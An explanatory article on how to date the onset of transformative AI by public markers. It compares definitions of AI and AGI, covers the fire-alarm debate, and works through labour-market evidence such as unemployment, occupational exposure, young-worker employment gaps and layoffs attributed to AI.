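# Dating the onset of transformative AI by public milestones: job losses, market booms, backlash and AGI announcements

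## What is being dated, and why anyone wants a date

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters, investors and governments want to know when it begins. Many of them try to date it by events that anyone can observe, such as mass layoffs, a rush of investment, a public backlash or a company's announcement that it has built human-level AI. An event or statistic used this way is a marker. Its threshold is the level it must reach, and how long it must stay there, before it counts.

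Markers are used to date the onset, the point from which AI's effects on society are large enough for people to see without special access or expertise. People who ask when AI will "arrive" mean several different things by the word, and much of their disagreement about timing comes from that.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify:

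- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages;
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

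A system could pass the test about jobs and wages in a laboratory before any employer had bought it, whereas the rough definition requires the transition itself. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither version strictly implies the other, so someone who uses both may end up with two dates.

The bar is also much higher than everyday talk of "transformative technologies" suggests, and Open Philanthropy later published a separate note to make this point. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish levels of change by historical comparison. Nuclear weapons transformed only warfare, while electricity changed most of life and raised productivity widely. In their account, only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the long-run trends in human welfare and output, and they reserve the label "radically transformative" for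 AI on that scale. An AI as important as electricity would therefore fall short of the Industrial Revolution standard. At every level, they also require the change to be practically irreversible. This condition is useful for setting a threshold, because a jump that fades within two years probably marks something other than the onset of transformative AI.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. RAND Europe (2025) uses almost the same wording. Other definitions require more, or something different. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition in its briefing *AGI* that required systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at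 most economically valuable work. The charter doesn't limit this to cognitive work, so nursing and plumbing count too.

These differences mattered little while AI was far from meeting any of the definitions. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that they matter now because AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder, so it may meet one definition years before another. Survey forecasts also depend on how the question defines human-level AI, with median dates as far apart as 2047 and 2116.

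Transformative AI could arrive without AGI, and AGI could arrive without transforming the economy. Karnofsky's example of the first is an AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology enormously, but lacks many ordinary human abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue for the second possibility in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they say a company could build something that meets a reasonable definition of AGI and see no immediate economic effect.

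### Four possible dates

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability comes when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when that ability is part of widely used products and working routines. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

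Public awareness needs a separate date, which is when most people believe that AI is changing their society. This date can fall before, between or after the other three.

The dates can be years apart, as a hypothetical case shows. In 2030 a laboratory finishes a system that can handle an insurance claim from the first phone call to the payment. In 2031 a documentary about it alarms the public, and most people polled are convinced that office work is finished. Insurers must replace old software and satisfy regulators, so they do not put the system into general use until 2036. In 2041 clerical employment falls far enough to show in national statistics. Someone who bet in 2029 that AI would "transform office work by 2035" would win if the bet were judged by capability or awareness, but lose if it were judged by deployment or transformation. If the insurers had instead quietly stopped replacing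 staff who left, awareness could have come last.

The onset belongs to the transformation stage, but a lay person must also be able to see the effect. An economist's estimate that AI has raised productivity by a tenth of a percentage point may be correct and still not mark the onset. People don't have to believe in the change already, but the evidence must be there for anyone who looks.

Researchers disagree about how long the gaps will be for AI. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan expect something similar for AI, because firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, while legislators and courts settle the rules. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and had an immediate effect on the war. They expect neither to be true of AGI, and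 conclude that people can recognise it only in retrospect. Sarma and colleagues treat electricity as a looser precedent, because software reaches customers through the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

Neither piece of evidence does much to settle how long the gap will be for AI. Electricity shows that it can last a generation, but factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, while much office work could adopt AI without new buildings. The ChatGPT figure counts people who tried a product, not firms that changed how they work. For someone choosing a marker, the safe assumption is that the gap is unknown, so the date of one stage is little help in dating the next.

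Some milestones deliberately span two stages. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, robots and factories that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. The AI would have to be running the mines, chip plants and power stations, so capable software alone would not be enough. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. Her work concerns whether AI could take over the world, and she says other purposes call for other milestones.

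### What people do with a date

Forecasters need a date to score their predictions, and bettors need one to settle their bets. Nobody can score the question "Will AI transform society by 2035?", so a forecasting site has to write a resolution criterion, the rule by which it will decide the answer. Sarma and colleagues observe that such rules necessarily narrow the milestone, and that a narrower milestone is easier to reach. This probably makes the dates on forecasting sites earlier than those in surveys that ask about AGI in a broad sense. A bettor's stake also stays locked up until the question resolves, which may take decades.

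Governments want dates to trigger policies, and different policies need to start at different stages. Security measures would start when AI reaches a certain capability, and help for displaced workers when effects on jobs are observed. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

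Funders and private individuals use dates to plan. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and wrote that this view was important to how highly his organisation ranked the risks of AI among its causes. A student weighing a long professional training, or a worker deciding whether to retrain, faces a similar decision on a smaller scale. All of them need warning, whereas a bettor can wait until the outcome is known.

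### Markers and their errors

Economists classify business-cycle statistics as leading, coincident or lagging, according to whether they move before, during or after a recession. Markers of AI's effects can be classified the same way. Spending on data centres may lead, because companies build in expectation of demand. Productivity figures may lag, as they did with electricity. Whether a marker leads or lags depends on the effect being dated, so anyone who calls a marker "leading" should name that effect. Wide use of chatbots, for example, lags the capability that made them possible but may lead a change in the labour market.

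A marker can fail by giving a false alarm, crossing its threshold when the effect is absent. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network of more than a million AI agents, caught the public's attention. Security researchers then found that humans had directed much of the activity, as Sarma and colleagues recount. A marker built on press coverage of autonomous AI would have crossed its threshold that month.

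A miss occurs when the effect is present but the marker stays below its threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan remark that the internet barely had any impact on GDP. Anyone relying on a surge in economic growth to date the internet's effect on daily life would therefore still have no date for it.

Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. It also tends to delay the date, which is a drawback even when the marker is eventually right. The best threshold depends on who is using the marker. A city that opens a retraining centre two years early wastes some money, while a wrongly settled bet pays the wrong person. A marker that is reliably met ten years after the event may suit a historian but be useless to the student.

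### The fire alarm debate

People have long argued about whether any marker could give warning. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI shared in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The essay is about warning of AGI as a capability, and its argument begins with an experiment involving smoke.

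In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In groups of three real participants, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each participant had behaved like a student alone, at least one would have reacted in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking the others, who are also trying to look calm.

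Yudkowsky notes that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because alarms so often go off without one. He infers that an alarm's role is to create common knowledge: everyone hears it, knows that everyone else has heard it, and can leave without looking foolish. He then argues that AGI will have no such alarm.

He argues partly from history that outsiders have little hope of foreseeing a breakthrough if the people closest to it could not. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

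Yudkowsky also argues that people misjudge how hard tasks are for machines, so the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mostly that narrow methods are enough for chess. A sceptic can say the same of the methods behind any achievement, and will sometimes be right. Yudkowsky concludes that no sign short of an actual running AGI will win general agreement ten, five or even two years ahead.

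The record since then supports the prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry in a guide to AI safety, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. Machines have achieved them, but no consensus that AGI is imminent has followed.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, disputes the premise about alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, in which the person alone got up to investigate and the people seated among actors stayed put. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, then moved quickly once a warden in a vest told them. She thinks alarms work through a mixture of effects that don't require everyone to lose their embarrassment at the same moment. They wake sleepers, hurt the ears, give a cautious person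 something to point to, and carry the authority of a landlord or fire brigade.

Grace's larger claim is that societies usually become worried without an alarm. Someone raises a concern half-jokingly, somebody else checks, and the worry grows or fades. Concern about the ozone layer began with small groups and grew when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976. A few scientists worried about recombinant DNA, and colleagues opposed them right up to the Asilomar conference on its risks. Grace accepts that fear of looking foolish slows this process but denies that it stops it.

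The smoke experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Eight groups is a small sample, and Grace notes that nobody in the room was in real danger. The podcast Skeptoid cites a later study of video recordings from three places, in which at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of public conflicts, and more often when more people were present. But a fight is unmistakable, while signs of advancing AI have so far been more like smoke from a vent, which could be steam. These objections therefore weaken Yudkowsky's analogy but don't refute it.

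### What each view implies for choosing a marker

If Yudkowsky is right, nobody should expect a leading marker that everyone accepts, or wait for one before preparing. His argument applies less to coincident and lagging markers, because it is about advance warning, which they aren't meant to give. He also expects any general panic to be unrelated to how close AGI is, which would make public alarm a poor guide. Even a running AGI, his one exception, might not end the argument, since Toner points to serious people who say that AGI already exists and others who put it a decade or more away.

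Grace draws a more practical lesson from the fact that people design fire alarms, choosing how much smoke sets them off and telling others in advance what to do. She advises doing the same for AI by finding measurable benchmarks, before the social pressure starts, whose importance does not rest on personal impressions. She also advises getting respected authorities to agree on what should follow when a threshold is reached, and publishing how far away it is. Her view that concern rises by steps also suggests using a series of markers.

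The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the amount of agreement a marker needs depends on its use. Two people making a bet only have to agree on a rule with each other, and a worker who decides to retrain when vacancies in her trade fall by a third doesn't need anyone else to agree. A government needs wide agreement, so Yudkowsky's objection still mostly applies there. AI systems have passed professional examinations, and tests meant to stay hard for years have become too easy for them, but Sarma and colleagues could not find any one of these milestones after which policy changed dramatically.

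## Job disruption as a marker

Mass job loss would be hard to overlook and belongs to the transformation stage. Governments already publish the statistics that would record it. The main difficulty is judging how much of a change in employment AI caused, because more than a million Americans are laid off in an ordinary month and payroll records don't give the cause.

Measures of job disruption range from the national unemployment rate to the layoffs that employers blame on AI. A broad measure moves only when an effect is large, and it doesn't show what caused the change. A narrow measure can detect a small effect early, but a threshold based on it may be crossed by disruption that most of the country never notices.

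### Unemployment and participation

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The week of that report, the Labor Department also reported the fewest new claims for unemployment benefits in more than 57 years. These figures make it unlikely that AI or anything else had caused mass job loss by the end of 2026.

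The unemployment rate can fall without more people finding work, though. It is the share of the labour force who have no job, are available for work and are looking for it, so people who stop looking are no longer counted. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the rate slipped from 4.1% as 178,000 people left the labour force. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) notes that the labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year before. Participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, had fallen to 61.8%.

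An unemployment threshold misses workers who stop looking for a job after AI takes over their work, so anyone who uses one to date job disruption should also track participation. But participation can fall for other reasons, and economists mostly point to retiring baby boomers and the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration. If discouraged workers were accumulating outside the labour force, the number of people there who want a job should be rising, but it fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million.

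Retirement and immigration also change what counts as weak hiring. Economists estimate that the US now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. If someone in 2024 had chosen "fewer than 50,000 new jobs a month" as a sign of trouble, a fairly healthy labour market could have met that threshold two years later.

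AI pushes unemployment both up and down. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment related to data centres has risen 319,000 above its trend since 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). The national unemployment rate shows only the net effect, so a construction boom could hide office job losses until it ends.

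IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists warned in October 2026 that weak demand could lead firms to automate faster, as it had in earlier periods of technological change. If so, unemployment would be most likely to cross its threshold during a recession, when it is hardest to separate job losses caused by AI from those with other causes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally releases each month's unemployment rate early in the next month, so publication adds little delay. Job disruption takes longer to show up in the rate, because firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and many people who lose one job soon find another. *Unemployment rate hit a four-year high last month* (Wallace, 2025) reports that a federal shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, and the government published no unemployment rate for that month, the first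 such gap in nearly 80 years. A threshold that requires several consecutive months needs a rule for such gaps.

### What "exposure" means

Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that monthly job figures show what happened but not why. To find the cause, researchers usually compare occupations whose work AI could do with those whose work it couldn't, and look for a gap that opens as AI spreads. This requires estimating each occupation's exposure to AI.

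The best-known method for measuring an occupation's exposure to AI comes from "GPTs are GPTs", a paper OpenAI published in 2023. The paper breaks each occupation into tasks and counts a task as exposed if AI could speed it up by 50% or more. The larger the share of exposed tasks, the more exposed the occupation. The paper estimates that 80% of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% at least half.

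High exposure doesn't necessarily mean that a job is about to disappear. If AI halves the time a bookkeeper spends on each client, her firm may employ fewer bookkeepers or take on more clients, and the exposure score is the same either way. The score also reflects what AI could do, which may differ from what people use it for. Anthropic publishes data on actual use of its chatbot Claude in its Economic Index, which sorts conversations by task and separates automation, where the user hands over the whole task, from augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared these data with exposure scores and found little correlation, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*.

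The choice of exposure score seems to matter less. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, analysed the US labour market using five different scores and got similar findings each time.

Unemployment is a much more informative marker when it is split by occupations' exposure to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), uses government survey data to make this comparison. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Work had become a little harder to find in both groups, but no more so in the occupations where AI should have done the most damage. The comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation.

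### The mix of occupations

If displaced workers quickly find other kinds of work, the mix of occupations may change a lot while unemployment hardly changes. The Yale researchers built their measure for this case. Friedman's *AI and Jobs* describes it as an occupational dissimilarity index. The researchers calculate it from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate.

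The standard form of such an index is

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(0)|

where sᵢ(0) is occupation i's share of all workers in the starting month and sᵢ(t) is its share t months later. The result is the proportion of workers who would have to change occupation to bring back the original mix. Suppose clerks, drivers and nurses start at 50%, 30% and 20% of the workforce and end at 45%, 30% and 25%. The absolute changes are 5, 0 and 5 points, and half their sum is 5%.

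The researchers measured how much the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and over similar periods after the introduction of computers and of the internet. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, the mix changed slightly faster than in the two earlier periods. But the faster change began before the launch, so AI may not be the main reason for it. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising.

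Yale's 2026 updates still find little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn reached the same conclusion after allowing for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations. In the June 2026 reading, movement between occupations and the length of unemployment in highly exposed roles were stable, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

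Even if AI's early effect on jobs resembles that of computers and the internet, a very large change could still follow, because both took decades to have their full effect on work. The starting points for the comparison are also debatable, since ChatGPT reached the public all at once, while computers have no clear date of arrival in the workplace.

The index has other weaknesses as a marker. It rises just as much when hospitals hire nurses as when insurers shed clerks, so a jump would mean little until someone checked which occupations had shrunk. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same and the index wouldn't move. Friedman objects that the index can't register changes inside a job. For example, the statistics still count someone as a translator if they used to translate and now correct machine drafts.

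The Yale researchers concede that their method could miss small disruptions to the job market, but are confident it would detect a severe one. That seems right for a rapid collapse of office work, provided displaced workers moved to other occupations or exposed jobs shrank faster than the rest.

Moder and Pommer, in *AI and the US labour market*, do find a shift in the mix of occupations, which they sort by the risk that AI will substitute for workers. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk jobs such as graphic design and rose by 13% in low-risk ones such as electrical work. High-risk jobs went from 35% to 33% of US employment. Moder and Pommer conclude that AI has already reallocated jobs, and their model controls for shocks to particular industries. But their base year is three years before ChatGPT, so the period includes the whole pandemic. An industry-level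 control wouldn't remove a shock such as remote work if it affected designers and electricians in the same industry differently. A change of two percentage points in six years is also slow, so it would be hard to set a threshold that distinguishes AI's effect from ordinary drift.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence of an AI effect concerns a much smaller group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. The study first appeared in August 2025 and was revised a year later.

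They used firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations, sorted the occupations into five groups by the "GPTs are GPTs" exposure score, and tracked the number of workers of each age in each group relative to November 2022.

The study found no widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the others, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall was 19% (1 − 0.89/1.10). Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed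 occupations grew by about 10%.

Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Home health care, for instance, has been hiring more young workers. A hiring surge there would widen the gap even if no young programmers lost their jobs, so a marker based on the gap should also require a fall in employment in the exposed jobs.

The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, so layoff data alone would not have shown it. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

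Two further results fit an AI explanation. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, young workers' employment fell more, by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation use. This link weakened steadily with workers' age. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for workers over 40.

Pay gives a weaker signal. Base salaries hardly diverged between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, but the data leave out bonuses and shares. Since ChatGPT's launch, advertised pay has risen more in exposed occupations than in others. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports that researchers at the job site Indeed put the difference at 5.7%, or 2.4% after comparing similar job titles and adjusting for seniority. The difference was smallest for entry-level jobs.

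Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They tested several rival explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, using firms with records back to 2018 and controlling for other characteristics of each occupation.

| Control added | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed |
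|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points (weakly significant) |
| All three together | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for education changes the estimate most. AI is good at the sort of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for degrees may remove part of AI's effect. Alternatively, something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. In that case, the estimate without the control would be too large, because it would include harm that AI didn't cause. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

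Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The researchers argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped once the earlier gain was gone. This is a good argument that the pandemic boom isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes that began to affect young office workers at about the same time.

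Job disruption could put the start of AI's effect in either 2022 or 2024. SIEPR's review cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, when AI models could do little office work. With additional controls, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024, when an AI effect is more plausible. However, Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) raises the possibility that firms hold back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, in which case the effect on jobs would come before the technology was in use.

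Other studies surveyed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab are similarly divided. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI compared with firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it is unrelated to whether firms encourage their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work accounts for the decline in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors could not reproduce that result in the ADP data, and suspect that differences between the data sets explain why. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

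The ADP firms also may not fully represent the country. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration.

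*Canaries* has also changed its headline figure. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and then 16%, from a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. After improvements to the data, that model's results became more sensitive to how it was set up, so the paper now leads with the simpler gap. By that measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. A bet made in 2025 on "the *Canaries* figure" would now be ambiguous, because it could refer to either measure.

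The gap has the advantage of speed as a marker, because ADP and Stanford update it monthly on a public dashboard. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026 employment was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in occupations highly exposed to AI and 1.1% higher in the least exposed. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 was down 1.3%.

### New graduates

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using Current Population Survey data through August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They thought 2026 might be the first year AI use at work was widespread enough for an effect to show.

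Unemployment among recent graduates runs nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the researchers compared summers only with other summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, to tell whether any rise was specific to new graduates or shared by all graduates or all young people. They found no spike in summer 2026 and no significant rise relative to either group.

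The official rate might have missed graduates who wanted work but weren't actively searching, for example because they were moving house. Fairlie and Wu call them the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds almost two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but that broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

Fairlie and Wu explain that a base year is hard to choose because researchers don't agree on when AI use became widespread, and because the pandemic disrupted the years that would otherwise serve as a baseline. They therefore compare 2026 with the previous four years instead of committing to one starting date.

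The choice of base period can decide the result. The US added 491,000 jobs a month during the hiring surge of 2021 and 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), so almost any later year looks weak by comparison. In 2025 the figure was only 9,700, which makes 2026 look good, but AI may already have been affecting hiring by 2025. SIEPR's review cites New York Federal Reserve data showing that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. A bettor who chose early 2023 as the base could claim a substantial rise, while Fairlie and Wu, looking at four summers, see no spike.

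These results don't necessarily contradict the ADP study. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed, but not as a programmer. The ADP figures also include young people without degrees. The household survey reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so the lack of a statistically significant increase doesn't rule out a modest one.

*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper published in September 2026, supports the café explanation. It classifies graduates by college major, so a computer science graduate who works in a café still counts as a computer science graduate. Graduates with the most exposed majors had initial employment about 5 points lower and initial earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

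It also suggests how Fairlie and Wu could have missed a real effect. If the most exposed majors made up a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in employment among them would lower employment for the whole group by only one point, half the ordinary summer swing. However, some of the decline among exposed majors may still be due to the end of the pandemic hiring boom, since these majors tend to lead to the occupations that grew most during it.

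### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs attract the most attention but are the weakest evidence. The usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from the 54,694 that ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why it’s so hard to find a job* (2025) reports for the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because the total fell from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The 2025 total had included 293,753 cuts linked to the US government's cost-cutting drive. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been 12%. A threshold defined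 as a share of layoffs can therefore be crossed because other layoffs fell.

The monthly counts for 2026 are extremely erratic:

| Month in 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

AI use at work can't have fallen by 97% between May and October and then grown sixteenfold in a month, so a few big announcements probably account for much of the movement in the figures. These announcements may also describe plans years from completion. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026) cautions that Challenger's report doesn't distinguish cuts due soon from others. Plans can also change. Meta scaled back part of its programme for smaller, AI-supported teams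 after concerns about productivity, reliability and security.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, and Challenger counted 193,226 from 2023 to October 2026. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos que las empresas atribuyeron* (2026) warns against adding the two totals, because nobody has published how far they overlap.

Both numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in October 2026, the lowest monthly figure since mid-2024, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). Goldman's 208,000 layoffs over 42 months average about 5,000 a month, which is roughly 0.3% of an ordinary month's layoffs, and Challenger's peak in May is about 2.4%. The 208,000 people are about 0.12% of the labour force of 170.5 million. If all of them had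 lost their jobs at once and none had found another, unemployment in November would have been about 4.1% instead of 4.0%.

These counts may overstate AI's role, because employers have reasons to mention it that have little to do with what it can do:

- Investors may reward it. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI, as CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) recounts.
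- Some technology firms are cutting staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, says that the money for those roles is being replaced whether or not the jobs are. Such losses are a real consequence of AI, but of investment in it, and could stop if the investment stopped.
- AI makes a respectable excuse for firms that hired too many people during the pandemic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

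The counts also leave a lot out. A company that freezes hiring or doesn't replace people who leave has no layoffs to announce. In the ADP data, this appears to be the main way AI has affected young workers so far. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists used a model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month in June. This is about twice the average of the announced layoffs in Goldman's count. There is no simple way to correct the counts, because the sizes of the overstatement and the omissions are both unknown.

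Employers have less reason to impress anyone when they answer a survey. In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Over the previous year, 11% of firms that use AI had reduced their workforce and 39% had increased it, while 12% of firms that don't use AI had reduced theirs. Only 9% of the AI users that made cuts said AI had played a major part, which is about 1% of all firms using AI. Where AI did play a part in cuts, far more employers said inexperienced workers were most affected than said experienced workers were.

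The government's survey of people who have lost their jobs has no question about whether AI was the cause, so Goldman Sachs economists devised a substitute, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*. They scored more than 15,000 people by their occupation's exposure to AI, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position, then labelled the top 30% as likely displaced by AI. People in this group who had lost their jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find work. The comparison may be useful, but it can't show how many people AI has displaced, because the method would label 30% as likely displaced even if AI had displaced nobody.

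Layoff announcements can still suggest where to look next. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that consumer product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, cited AI for job cuts in November 2026. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. If AI is behind these cuts, payroll data should show insurance employment falling over the next year or two.

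### Choosing a measure for mass disruption

The gap among young workers is too small to stand out in the national unemployment rate, even if AI caused all of it. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in the ADP data in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs, or roughly 4% of all jobs, were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point gap in 4% of jobs is a little under 1% of employment. Even on the extreme assumption that everyone affected ended up out of work, this would add about a quarter of a point a year to the unemployment rate over three and a half years. The actual rate fell by twice that amount between November 2025 and November 2026.

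Mass disruption should therefore have its own marker. The best candidate is a large and lasting rise in the number of people without work, including those who want a job but have stopped looking, with a larger rise in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The size of the rise would show that the disruption is national, and the comparison between occupations would give some reason to attribute it to AI. The second condition would help to rule out a recession that mainly hit construction and factories, but not one that mainly hit offices. By the SIEPR figures, neither condition had been met by 2026.

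An unemployment marker would at best coincide with the disruption, and would more likely lag it, since unemployment rises only after firms have stopped hiring and begun to dismiss people. It would also miss a disruption in which nearly everyone found other, perhaps worse, work. Yale's index could date such a disruption if the share of workers in jobs exposed to AI fell at the same time.

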